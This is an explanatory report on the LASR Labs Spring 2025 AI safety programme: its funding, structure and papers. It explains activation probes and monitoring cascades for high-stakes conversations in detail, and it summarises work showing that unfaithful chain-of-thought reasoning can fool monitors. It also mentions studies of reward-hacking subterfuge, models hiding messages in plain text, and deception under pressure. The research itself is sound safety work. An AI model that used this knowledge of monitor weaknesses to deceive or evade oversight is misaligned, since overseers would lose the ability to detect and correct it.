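# LASR Labs Spring 2025: the call for applications, the research projects and the papers

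## What did the Spring 2025 call offer, and how did the programme work?

London AI Safety Research Labs (LASR Labs) is a full-time programme in London in which teams write research papers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Each team has three or four members and is supervised by an experienced researcher. The programme is meant for people who want to join a technical AI safety team within about a year. Each round lasts thirteen weeks, and the Spring 2025 round ran from 10 February to 9 May.

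LASR Labs posted the call for its Spring 2025 round in October 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers use. It described its aim as reducing the risk of "loss of control to advanced AI", the part of AI safety concerned with a future in which people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. It wanted projects relevant to practical decisions, and each project was to address a concrete threat model, a specific account of how the harm would come about.

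### Who runs it, and who pays

The programme began as AI Safety Hub Labs. In the summer of 2023, according to a review of that year's projects by AI Safety Hub (2023), groups of three to five people worked for twelve weeks, some of them part-time, and nobody received a stipend because the organisers lacked the money. The goal was already a paper in the style of a machine-learning conference or workshop. The five projects dealt with:

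- deception in language models
- collusion between AI agents
- a method for reading what a model knows off its internal state
- the different ways of writing down a goal for a learning agent
- what language models come to rely on when developers train them further by reward

LASR Labs' call for Winter 2027 lists Felix Hofstätter, a participant in the deception project, among its recent supervisors.

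The programme had its present name, LASR Labs, by the summer of 2024. At that time it asked for twelve weeks of full-time work in teams of four. The Spring 2025 round lasted thirteen weeks and was slightly more flexible about team size.

LASR is now run by Arcadia Impact, a London charity with several programmes for people seeking careers in AI safety and related fields. Erin Robertson founded and co-directed Arcadia and ran LASR, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Erin Robertson*. It is unclear how and when the programme passed from AI Safety Hub to Arcadia, but LASR was already listed among Arcadia's projects in an October 2024 grant. Arcadia registered as a charity on 27 February 2025, in the third week of the Spring programme, according to the Charity Commission's *ARCADIA IMPACT* entry.

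The grants on public record come from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It gave AI Safety Hub £37,359 for the Labs programme, which it described as matching students with mentors. It gave a larger grant of £230,010 (about $288,732) to the programme under its new name, LASR Labs. Open Philanthropy said this grant was to support the "AI safety fellowship program", which helps people move into full-time careers in the field. The grant's date is uncertain and its description doesn't link it to Spring 2025, so it can't be assumed to be that round's budget. It would pay the Spring stipend for about twenty people, with almost nothing left over.

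A third grant is firmly dated to October 2024, the month of the call, when Open Philanthropy recommended £1,256,600 for Arcadia Impact. *Arcadia Impact* (2024), Good Ventures' grant notice, says the money was for a shared office, London groups devoted to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), and AI safety projects including LASR. How much of it reached LASR is not public. Joe Hardie, Arcadia's other co-director, told Gergő Gaspar, who interviews organisers of such programmes, that Open Philanthropy was Arcadia's main funder. He was happy with the relationship but counted the dependence as a risk, since a change in one funder's priorities could end the support. The tie became closer in one respect in May 2026, when Robertson joined Coefficient Giving as an associate program officer for technical AI safety.

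### From application to paper

The order of events matters more here than it would for most courses, because applicants learned about the research in stages.

| When | Step | What an applicant could know about the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27 October 2024 | Application | Four broad areas, and five papers from the previous round |
| Between the deadline and mid-December | Work test and interview | Supervisors' names from early December, if LASR kept to its plan |
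| Mid-December 2024 | Offers | The same |
| From 10 February 2025 | Week 0 | The proposals themselves |
| End of week 0 | Participants state preferences and LASR forms the teams | All the proposals |
| The twelve weeks to 9 May 2025 | Research, writing and submission | Their own project |

LASR Labs asked for technical ability, practicality and communication skills. Technical ability meant strong quantitative skills and at least some experience of machine learning. Practicality meant being willing to try things and get on with the work before everything is clear. Communication included "reasoning transparency", which means showing readers how the writer reached a conclusion and how sure they are of it. LASR Labs did not formally require experience, but it expected successful applicants to have some of the usual background, such as a finished or ongoing doctorate in a relevant subject, research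 or machine-learning work in industry, or practice with language models.

In an email to the Women in Machine Learning list, headed *LASR Labs: Apply by Oct 27th*, Robertson (2024) asked for slightly more experience, about two years in a relevant postgraduate programme or industry role. The two descriptions are compatible, but a recent graduate who read only the email might well not have applied. Hardie told Gaspar that past participants included undergraduates, people with doctorates and software engineers with several years of experience, and that most were at the more experienced end.

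Hardie also said that applicants submitted a CV and written answers, then took a coding test, then had an interview. Arcadia hired contractors to help read the first-stage applications, almost entirely by hand. About 500 people had applied to the round he was discussing, which was probably Summer 2025, the round after this one, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the competition for Spring places. The "work test" in the Spring call was presumably much the same coding test.

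Participants received £11,000 for living expenses, about £846 a week, and LASR also provided food, office space and travel. It helped people without the right to work in the UK to get a visa. Everyone worked in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity and research centre with a shared office for AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy supports LISA too, and granted it £1,268,000 in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). Participants shared the building with researchers from organisations including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

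Participants had no projects in week 0, the opening week. They studied and criticised what LASR Labs called "a handful" of proposals, and looked at how each line of research was supposed to lead to something useful. LASR said it spent one of the programme's 13 weeks on this because telling promising projects from unpromising ones is a skill that often takes many years to acquire. At the end of the week, participants said which projects they preferred, and LASR matched them into teams. They were not guaranteed a project they preferred, and the call contains no rule for projects that too many people wanted.

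Twelve weeks remained to write a paper and submit it. LASR offered reading groups, talks by established researchers, career coaching, and help with staying productive. It accepted any of three kinds of paper, and they differ a good deal in what they prove:

- A preprint is a manuscript that its authors put online themselves. No referee has to approve it.
- A workshop paper has passed a review, usually a light one, for a small meeting that takes place alongside a big conference. Workshop papers are often short, and many workshops allow authors to submit a fuller version to a conference later.
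- A main conference paper has passed full review for the central programme of a conference such as NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, the leading venues in machine learning. These conferences turn down most of what they receive.

So a team could meet the programme's requirement by finishing a paper, without persuading anyone outside the programme of its merit. Where a paper appeared is therefore better evidence of its quality than the fact that it exists.

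### What the call revealed about the projects

Very little. LASR Labs wrote that it was "excited about a range of areas" for Spring and named four of them, without definitions. They are all established lines of work:

- Automated interpretability. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network stand for. There are far too many for people to examine one by one, so researchers have a language model write a description of what each component responds to. They then test the description by how well it predicts when the component becomes active.
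- Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on tasks that the human supervisor cannot easily check, such as a very long piece of code. One approach has a second AI system criticise the first one's answer. Another has two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Capability evaluations are tests of what a model is able to do, above all where the ability would be dangerous, as with breaking into computer systems. A low score can mislead if the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance.
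- AI control starts from the assumption that a model may be working against the people who use it, and looks for precautions that would prevent serious harm even then. A typical arrangement has a weaker but more trusted model read what the stronger one produces and pass anything suspicious to a person.

These four areas look more like standing interests than a summary of existing projects. In the same passage, LASR Labs was still inviting researchers interested in supervising to write in, so some of the programme's research probably did not exist yet. LASR Labs also listed the same four areas, in the same order, on its website when it advertised the Winter 2026 round.

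LASR promised to name the supervisors by early December 2024, but no public list of the Spring 2025 supervisors or projects has turned up from that month or later. LASR may have told applicants privately, or published a list and removed it. No copy of the call has turned up on the Effective Altruism Forum either, where LASR advertised some later rounds. The next call, for Summer 2025, closed on 26 April, two weeks before the Spring teams finished, and showed the Summer 2024 papers again instead of the Spring projects. The Spring projects therefore have to be inferred from the Spring papers.

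Those five Summer 2024 papers were the most concrete thing an applicant had to go on:

- *A is for Absorption*, on a tool for breaking down a language model's internal state
- *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, on parts of that internal state where small changes hardly affect the output
- *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, on artificial internal states for an older OpenAI model, put together from the features that such a tool finds
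- *Honesty to Subterfuge*, on models that learn to get a high score by cheating on the task
- *Hidden in Plain Text*, on models that pass each other secret messages in ordinary-looking text

*A is for Absorption*, which Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised, gives a fair idea of the scale of a LASR project. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal state down into a small number of active features, in the hope that each one has a meaning a person can recognise. The team tested more than 200 of them on identifying the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. Features that seemed to track a given letter were unreliable and did much worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train directly on the same internal state. In "absorption", a feature for words beginning with S fails to activate on a particular S-word because a more specific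 feature represents the initial S instead. The team attributed part of the problem to training, which rewards sparse autoencoders for using few features and reconstructing the original accurately, whereas researchers want a breakdown they can understand.

### Applying before seeing the projects

People who applied in October 2024 were choosing a programme and a way of working rather than a specific project. If LASR kept to its timetable, successful candidates knew who the supervisors were when they decided whether to accept, and a supervisor's earlier work is a decent guide to what they will propose. But candidates had to commit to thirteen weeks in London, and in some cases leave a job, before they had read any proposals.

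Unlike LASR, other programmes that season let applicants see the projects before applying. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, started its remote Spring 2025 round on the same day as LASR, 10 February, and gave applicants 46 projects to look through. AI Safety Camp, an online programme from January to April 2025, published summaries of all its projects with its call. Later in 2025, Pivotal (2025), whose nine-week fellowship also takes place at LISA, moved to a "mentor-first approach", in which candidates apply to particular mentors. Pivotal argued that projects are better defined from the start when researchers who have thought about what is worth doing set them out in advance.

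LASR's supervisors also proposed the projects, so participants did not have to invent their own. But LASR had participants choose late, on the theory that a newcomer who has spent a week analysing five or six proposals will choose better than one who has skimmed their titles on a web page. That seems right for somebody who is new to the field and has no fixed interests. It works badly for somebody who already knows that they want to work on, say, AI control, because the round might contain no such project or give the place to someone else. The late choice also meant that LASR could not match applicants to projects, so it had to select them on general ability.

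There is some evidence that participants liked the result. LASR Labs reported that people in the previous round rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.25 out of 10 on average, with a net promoter score of +75 (the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less). One praised the "well-scoped projects" in a testimonial. But five teams of four make about twenty people, LASR chose which testimonials to print, and the survey covered only people who had accepted the arrangement, not those who stayed away because they could not see the projects.

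### How LASR compared itself with similar programmes

The call also briefly compared LASR Labs with MATS, PIBBSS, ERA and Pivotal. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, is reputedly the largest; *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports 60 scholars and 15 mentors that summer. PIBBSS runs a fellowship that draws on fields studying intelligent behaviour in nature and tries to apply their insights to AI risks. ERA is a summer fellowship in Cambridge, for which Open Philanthropy recommended £809,000, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024).

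LASR Labs expected each of the four to be an "excellent opportunity". It suggested that LASR might suit people who were open to learning in depth about many kinds of project, who wanted above all to produce an academic-style paper, and who liked working in a team whose members are accountable to each other. It did not claim to have better supervisors or better research. The first point presents the late choice of project as an attraction. The point about teams is the most substantial, since three or four people working full-time for twelve weeks can run far more experiments than one person with a mentor.

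### What has changed since

Most of the changes are small, and some were made as early as Summer 2025. For that round LASR Labs wanted machine learning engineering experience, where the Spring call had asked only for "at least some machine learning experience". It also replaced "practicality" with "research ability", which now included being able to develop a theory of change, a reasoned account of how a project would reduce risk. Workshops on writing, engineering and research replaced the reading groups.

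The stipend stayed at £11,000 through the Summer 2026 round. In the call for that round, LASR Labs named the supervisors and topics of the round then in progress, which it had not done in 2024, so applicants could at least see what current teams were working on. It had also begun to describe its purpose as reducing existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, where it used to speak of loss of control.

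The latest call is for Winter 2027, which starts on 11 January. LASR Labs now pays £15,000, up by a little over a third. It lists guidance on "automating research workflows" first among the support it offers, and recommends the programme to people who want to develop "augmented/automated research skills". The Spring 2025 call included nothing similar. LASR also emphasises week 0 much more. It tells applicants that two equally well-executed projects "can differ enormously in how much they matter", and that choosing the question is often the highest-leverage research decision. It adds that hiring managers prize research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing.

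The basic design is the same as in Spring 2025: thirteen weeks at LISA, teams of three or four, a week of judging proposals, matching by preference, and twelve weeks to submit a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper. Applications for Winter 2027 closed on 20 September 2026, and LASR had again not yet announced the supervisors when it published the call.

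## Which papers came out of the cohort, and who supervised them?

Two papers clearly came out of the Spring 2025 round. LASR's own figures imply that there were others, most likely two but possibly four, but no other paper found so far credits the round.

*CoT Red-Handed* appeared first. It studies chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Arnav, Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues (2025) announced the paper on LessWrong on 2 June, in a post titled *Unfaithful Reasoning Can Fool Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. They found that the written reasoning helps a monitor in some cases and misleads it in others. Because the post and the paper have different titles, it is easy to count the project twice.

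Mary Phuong supervised the team. The post does not list her employer, but it was probably Google DeepMind. LASR Labs said that spring that some of its supervisors had come from there. The team had five members, one more than the maximum in the call for applications.

The second paper is *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025). It tests whether small classifiers that read a model's internal state can pick out conversations in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of the University of Cambridge supervised it. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who was at Harvard, NTT Research and the interpretability company Goodfire, gave additional guidance, and David Krueger of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, gave support. The team announced the paper on LessWrong on 21 July in a post of the same title (Arrrlex,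 williambankes and colleagues, 2025).

| Paper | Team | Supervisor | Closest area in the call | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoT Red-Handed* | Benjamin Arnav, Pablo Bernabeu-Pérez, Nathan Helm-Burger, Tim Kostolansky, Hannes Whittingham | Mary Phuong, probably Google DeepMind | AI control | Reportedly NeurIPS 2025 |
| *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* | William Bankes, Phil Blandfort, Alex McKenzie, Urja Pawar | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, University of Cambridge | AI control, using interpretability methods | Preprint; NeurIPS 2025 is likely but unconfirmed |

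Both teams wrote that they had done the research for "LASR Labs 2025", without naming a season. They must have meant the Spring round, which ended on 9 May, because the Summer round did not begin until 28 July, a week after the second announcement. The teams also knew each other's work. McKenzie and colleagues thanked four of Phuong's five participants for comments on early drafts.

The venue of the probe paper is less certain. McKenzie and colleagues thanked "the reviewers", so the paper had been peer reviewed somewhere, and they cited work from July 2025, so they were still revising it after its first release in June. Both facts are consistent with a submission to NeurIPS or to another conference.

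### How the projects fitted the call

Both teams worked on monitoring, which is closest to AI control among the four areas LASR named in its call. Phuong's project fits that area better. LASR wanted research on loss of control, whereas the probe paper is mostly about ordinary conversations where a bad answer could hurt somebody, such as requests for medical or investment advice. McKenzie and colleagues left situations that are "high-stakes for the AI itself", such as a model scheming against its developers, to future work. Monitoring tools built for ordinary conversations may well help in those situations too, but the paper does not test that.

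The probe team also built on a result from the previous round. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had found that sparse autoencoder features miss cases they should catch. McKenzie and colleagues cited this as one reason for using simple probes instead. Joseph Bloom, who had supervised the earlier paper, also advised the probe team.

Neither paper is a capability evaluation or automated interpretability work. Other Spring teams may have covered those areas, or the round may have had no such projects.

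### Looking for the other papers

The best hint of a third team is in the call for Summer 2025, which closed while the Spring teams were still at work. LASR Labs wrote there that its supervisors had included people from Google DeepMind, leading British universities and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Phuong would account for Google DeepMind and Krasheninnikov for one of the universities, which suggests that someone from the Institute supervised a Spring project. But LASR was describing all its rounds up to that point, so the person from the Institute could have been a 2024 supervisor who worked there at the time or moved there afterwards.

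In the probe paper's acknowledgements, McKenzie and colleagues thanked Leo Richter and Tanush Chopra, along with the four members of Phuong's team, for comments on drafts. Richter and Chopra may have belonged to another Spring team, or they may have had nothing to do with the programme.

Since LASR accepted preprints, some Spring papers may be hard to find. A Summer 2025 team supervised by David Lindner put the full version of its paper on LASR's website, and a Spring team could have done the same. Other teams may have published late or not credited LASR.

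### Half of how many?

In its call for Summer 2026, LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS had accepted 50% of the papers from the Spring 2025 cohort. In its Winter 2027 call, it listed three main conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of them an oral, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. An oral is a talk on the conference's main programme, which few accepted papers get; most are presented as posters. LASR Labs did not name the papers in this list or the rounds they came from.

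All three conference papers and the workshop award must come from the Spring 2025 round or an earlier one. NeurIPS closed its 2025 submissions in mid-May, days after the Spring programme ended, and ICML took place in July, before the Summer teams had started. Going by the dates, either of the two known Spring papers could have won the award.

If exactly half of the Spring papers got in, the cohort produced an even number of them. Its size then depends on how many of the three conference papers were from Spring:

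| Conference papers from Spring 2025 | Papers in the cohort | Participants, at three or four per team | Papers still to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Six | 18 to 24 | Four |
| Two | Four | 12 to 16 | Two |
| One | Two | 6 to 8 (the two known teams had nine) | None |

The last row is unlikely, because a round with only two teams would have been unusually small. The programme ran five projects in 2023 and produced five papers in 2024, and LASR named six supervisors for Winter 2026, including Krasheninnikov. The choice between four papers and six depends mainly on the oral.

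LASR's statements leave it unclear whether the NeurIPS 2025 oral presentation came from the Spring 2025 cohort. The Summer 2026 call mentions the 50% figure and "even an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025" in the same sentence, as two examples of LASR papers doing well at conferences, so the oral could be from any round. In an email to the Women in Machine Learning list, *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, Nawab (2026) wrote on LASR's behalf that the Spring 2025 cohort had a 50% acceptance rate, "with one paper selected for an oral presentation". Nawab may have known which paper it was, but the email is a short version of the call, and whoever shortened it could easily have merged the two examples.

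The obvious alternative for the oral is *A is for Absorption*, from Summer 2024. It got into a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and Chanin and colleagues had a mathematical proof as well as experiments, so they could have submitted a fuller version to the main conference a year later. Nothing in the paper or in LASR's calls confirms this.

Still, a cohort of four papers looks like the better guess. The two known Spring papers and *A is for Absorption* would account for all three of LASR's conference papers. A cohort of six requires a third Spring paper at the main conference. If Nawab was right about the oral, that paper may be the most successful of the round, and it would be strange for it to be the hardest to find.

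Both estimates assume that LASR divided by all the papers the cohort wrote. But Nawab called the figure an "acceptance rate", which normally means acceptances divided by submissions. If five teams wrote papers and four submitted them, two acceptances would also give 50%. The figure might also include workshop papers, since LASR had counted NeurIPS workshop papers as successes in earlier years. It would then be of little use for working out how many Spring papers reached the main conference.

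### Did the papers do better than in earlier years?

The Spring 2025 cohort probably did better than earlier ones, even though its 50% acceptance rate is lower. That figure most likely refers to the main conference, while most of the earlier acceptances were to workshops. LASR Labs reported that four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted to NeurIPS workshops or to ICLR, and that all five groups in 2024 had papers accepted to NeurIPS workshops.

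NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of the papers submitted to its main conference, so LASR's teams did about twice as well as the average. That is a good result for people who had twelve weeks to do the research and write it up, but it is weak evidence of quality because there were so few papers. If each of four papers had an independent one-in-four chance of acceptance, at least two would get in about 26% of the time. For at least three out of six, the figure is about 17%.

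### Where the participants went

LASR Labs also said in its Summer 2026 call that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts had gone on to work in AI safety or security. It gave the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team and Coefficient Giving as examples of employers. The figure combines earlier cohorts, so it is not specific to Spring 2025. LASR did not publish how many alumni the figure covers, how many of them it had traced, or how long they had to stay in the field to count.

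It is also unclear what LASR counts as work. LASR added that many alumni had continued working with their supervisors or were doing AI safety research as part of a doctorate, and the 90% may or may not include them. Benjamin Arnav of the *CoT Red-Handed* team, for example, went on to the Summer 2025 round of MATS, one of the programmes to which LASR had compared itself. There he worked with Yulong Lin on detecting AI sabotage of research, again under Mary Phuong. This is clearly AI safety research, and a sign that the supervision had gone well, but MATS is another training programme rather than a permanent job.

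Even if the 90% is accurate, it does not show how much LASR contributed. LASR selects people who are already heading for the field, and many of them would have found work in it anyway. A fairer test would follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place, but LASR has not published such a test.

LASR Labs repeated the 90% figure in its Winter 2027 call and added the EU AI Act office and Geodesic Research to the list of employers. Its Summer 2025 call listed employers without a percentage.

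The programme's rating of 9.25 out of 10 in the Spring call for applications came from the Summer 2024 participants. No rating from the Spring participants has turned up.

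## How does the cohort's paper on detecting high-stakes conversations work, and what did it find?

Companies that run chatbots need a way to notice conversations that could end in serious harm. They can have a second language model check every conversation, but this is expensive, roughly doubling the computing bill if the second model is as large as the first. McKenzie and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025, tested a much cheaper check that reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed.

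A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations, which it changes in every layer of its network. An activation probe uses these activations to predict one property of a text. In this paper, the property is whether the interaction is high-stakes, meaning that the context indicates that what the model says or does "could lead to substantial real-world consequences".

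In one high-stakes message from the training data, someone in a small coastal town asks how to gather evidence that a chemical plant is illegally discharging waste, before the damage to the sea becomes irreversible. In a low-stakes one, an anxious teacher asks how to revive her students' interest in the school composting project. Both writers sound worried and the messages are about equally long, so tone and length don't reveal which one is high-stakes.

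### From activations to a score

McKenzie and colleagues took most of their activations from Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They used layer 31 of its 80 layers, where each token has 8,192 activations. A linear probe has one learned weight for each of them. Write a for the activations of one token and θ for the weights. Then θ · a means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. A function called the sigmoid, σ, squeezes this sum into a number between 0 and 1:

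p = σ(θ · a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ · a))

A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the weights so that p is high for high-stakes examples and low for the others.

A conversation has many tokens, so the probe has to combine their scores before applying the sigmoid. The mean probe takes the plain average over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) × (θ · a₁ + θ · a₂ + … + θ · aₙ)

The attention probe has two sets of weights. One set, v, scores each token as before. The other, q, determines how much that token counts:

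wᵢ = e^(q · aᵢ) / (e^(q · a₁) + … + e^(q · aₙ))

f = w₁(v · a₁) + w₂(v · a₂) + … + wₙ(v · aₙ)

The w's are positive and add up to 1, so this is a weighted average. For example, if a message had three tokens with scores of 4, 0 and −1, the plain average would be 1, which the sigmoid would turn into 0.73. With attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted average would be 3.1, which the sigmoid would turn into 0.96. In a real message about laundering money, the team found that the words "money" and "launder" had both high scores and high attention weights.

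The team also tried using only the last token, only the highest-scoring token, or the highest average within any run of 40 tokens. These did worse overall, probably because the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation. A "softmax" probe, which gives more weight to high-scoring tokens without a second set of learned weights, did about as well as the attention probe.

### Training on invented messages, testing on other people's data

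OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages. When the team asked it directly for high- and low-stakes examples, it relied on words that revealed which kind each example was. So the team had it first write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and the same sorts of people. It then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, format and language (English, French, German and Hindi).

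GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes, and its confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. The team dropped messages with middling stakes (4 to 7) or low confidence (below 8). They also trained a classifier that only counts words, and removed messages containing the words it relied on most. Word counts alone still classified 88.9% of the training data correctly, which left a concern that the probe had only learned vocabulary. But a similar word-based classifier did much worse than the attention probe on the test data, so the probe had learned more than which words signal high stakes.

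For testing, the team used six existing datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, including harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Short prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, in several languages | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 |
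| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

The team described these datasets as real-world data, although ToolACE is synthetic. GPT-4o labelled these examples too. The team again removed ambiguous cases, then balanced each dataset so that half the examples were high-stakes.

They compared the probes with language models from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families in two ways. They prompted six models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to classify each conversation, and measured the probability each model assigned to the answers "high" and "low". They also fine-tuned (further trained) the four smallest models on the same synthetic messages used to train the probes.

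### How well did the probes do?

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a method gives a random high-stakes example a higher score than a random low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Mean AUROC on the six test datasets |
|---|---|
| Attention probe, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 |
| Attention probe, Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 |
| Attention probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 |
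| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | 0.929 or 0.970 |
| Prompted Gemma-3-27B | 0.945 |
| Prompted Gemma-3-12B | 0.908 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 0.877 or 0.916 |
| Prompted Llama-3.2-1B | 0.766 |
| Prompted Gemma-3-1B | 0.713 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Above the 70B probe (charted only) |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B and both 1B models | Below the 70B probe (charted only) |

McKenzie and colleagues gave two different averages for two of the prompted models without explaining the difference. The lower pair fits better with their statement that the probe beat the prompted Llama-3.1-8B. With either pair, the prompted 70B model beat the probe, and the probe performed about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The comparison with fine-tuned models is less reliable, because Gemma-3-12B did worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and the team suspected that they had not found good training settings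 for it.

AUROC also doesn't show how many high-stakes conversations a detector misses when false alarms must be rare. If the threshold allows false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe catches about 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model catches about 55%. Neither is good enough to be relied on alone where a false alarm would interrupt an innocent user.

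The probe was noticeably less accurate on the test datasets than on synthetic messages. Its AUROC on synthetic test data was over 0.99, which means it ranked fewer than one in 100 pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages in the wrong order. Its average across the test datasets was 0.916, or about one pair in 12 wrong. Results also varied widely between datasets. The probe scored 0.95 on the Anthropic conversations and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, where only the prompted Llama-3.3-70B did better. On Mental Health it did worse than nearly all the language models and wrongly flagged short posts such as "What's the schedule?" as high-stakes.

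Adding a few labelled examples from the target data recovered most of the loss. With 32 examples, the mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94, and McKenzie and colleagues reported more than 0.97 with 256, better than the prompted 70B model. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone building such a monitor. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the team did not fine-tune the language models on the same extra examples.

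### What does a million times cheaper mean?

The team estimates that the attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter monitor needs 16 billion, about a million times as many, and the 70B model needs 140 billion. These figures leave out training and assume that the chatbot is Llama-3.3-70B, so the activations the probe needs have already been computed. Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface, without access to its activations, would not get this saving.

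The practical gain is also smaller than the ratio suggests. By the same estimates, an 8B monitor adds about 11% to the compute needed to run a 70B chatbot, and a probe reduces that to almost nothing. The saving matters much more when the alternative is a monitor as large as the chatbot, or when a company wants to run dozens of different checks on every conversation.

### Screening with a probe first

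The natural way to use the probe is to have it screen every conversation and pass the ones it flags to a larger model. The team could then set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms, since these would only use some extra computing. They suggested false-alarm rates of 20 to 40% might be acceptable at this first stage.

Here is an illustration with 100,000 conversations, of which 1% are high-stakes. Suppose that the probe catches 85% of the high-stakes conversations and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It passes on 850 high-stakes and 19,800 harmless conversations. Suppose that the larger model then confirms 80% of the first group and wrongly confirms 5% of the second. Those four rates and the 1% base rate are invented, but the first two rows of the table use the detection rates that the team measured at 1% false alarms:

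| Arrangement | Conversations the larger model processes | High-stakes conversations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 430 | 990 |
| Larger model alone | 100,000 | 550 | 990 |
| Probe, then larger model | 20,650 | 680 | 990 |

With these numbers, the two stages together catch more high-stakes conversations than the larger model alone, using about a fifth of the compute. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the two methods will sometimes make the same mistake, and the second stage will then remove fewer false alarms. The second stage also cannot recover the 150 high-stakes conversations that the probe missed. Even in the best row, most of the final alarms are false because high-stakes conversations are rare in this example.

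McKenzie and colleagues ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. The probe's classification is least certain for these conversations, so a second score should help most there. Using the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the conversations gave about the same AUROC as using it on all of them. Even a fine-tuned 1B model that performed worse than the probe improved the combined result.

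But the team advised against using this design in a real system. It was meant to label conversations as high- or low-stakes as well as possible with a fixed amount of computing. In practice, the label would be a reason to check for something else, such as deception or dangerous advice, and the clearest high-stakes cases would need that check most.

### Who decides what is high-stakes?

The concept of high stakes is vague, as the team acknowledged, and GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing. A probe that had only learned to predict GPT-4o's labels would therefore score well. To check those labels, the team labelled 20 examples from each test dataset by hand. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 86.7% of the time and one another's only 77.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o's labels are reasonable, but the sample is small and the annotators were the paper's main contributors.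 On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural knowledge, the annotators agreed with one another only 58% of the time.

Sometimes the text does not contain enough information for anyone to judge whether the stakes are high. Quoting a share price is routine in most conversations, but may be high-stakes if a trading company's software acts on the answer. The team attributed many of the probe's misses on ToolACE to cases like this.

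The test data also differ from real traffic in ways that make every method look better. Real conversations include the ambiguous cases that the team removed, and high-stakes ones are unlikely to make up half of them. The team replied that the six test datasets are very unlike the training messages, with average lengths from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the training messages. This is a good answer to the objection that the probe only works on data resembling its training set, but an operator can't use it to estimate how many alarms to expect in a day.

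The team hoped that looking for high-stakes conversations might help find deceptive AI, since earlier research had found that models deceive more under pressure. Their own check gave mixed results. Higher stakes went with more deception in two sets of tests and less in a third, in which a model had to tell an auditor about a possible rule violation. Two more sets showed no clear relation. For now, the probe can find conversations that deserve attention, but a separate method would have to detect the deception.

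### From the LASR paper to working monitors

Google DeepMind has built directly on the paper. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They combined attention weights with the LASR team's probe that uses the highest average over any short run of tokens. Arthur Conmy, one of the Gemini paper's two lead authors, had also advised the LASR team.

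The original version of that probe had been one of the weaker ones in the LASR tests. It proved valuable at Google because the inputs there were much longer. LASR's longest test examples had about 4,000 tokens, whereas Google's long inputs could have around a million, mostly computer code. Averaging over that many tokens dilutes the signal from a single harmful request. The mean probe missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs and an ordinary attention probe missed 88%, but the combined version missed only 3%, even though the researchers had trained it only on short inputs. It did not raise many more false alarms, flagging 1.2% of long harmless inputs.

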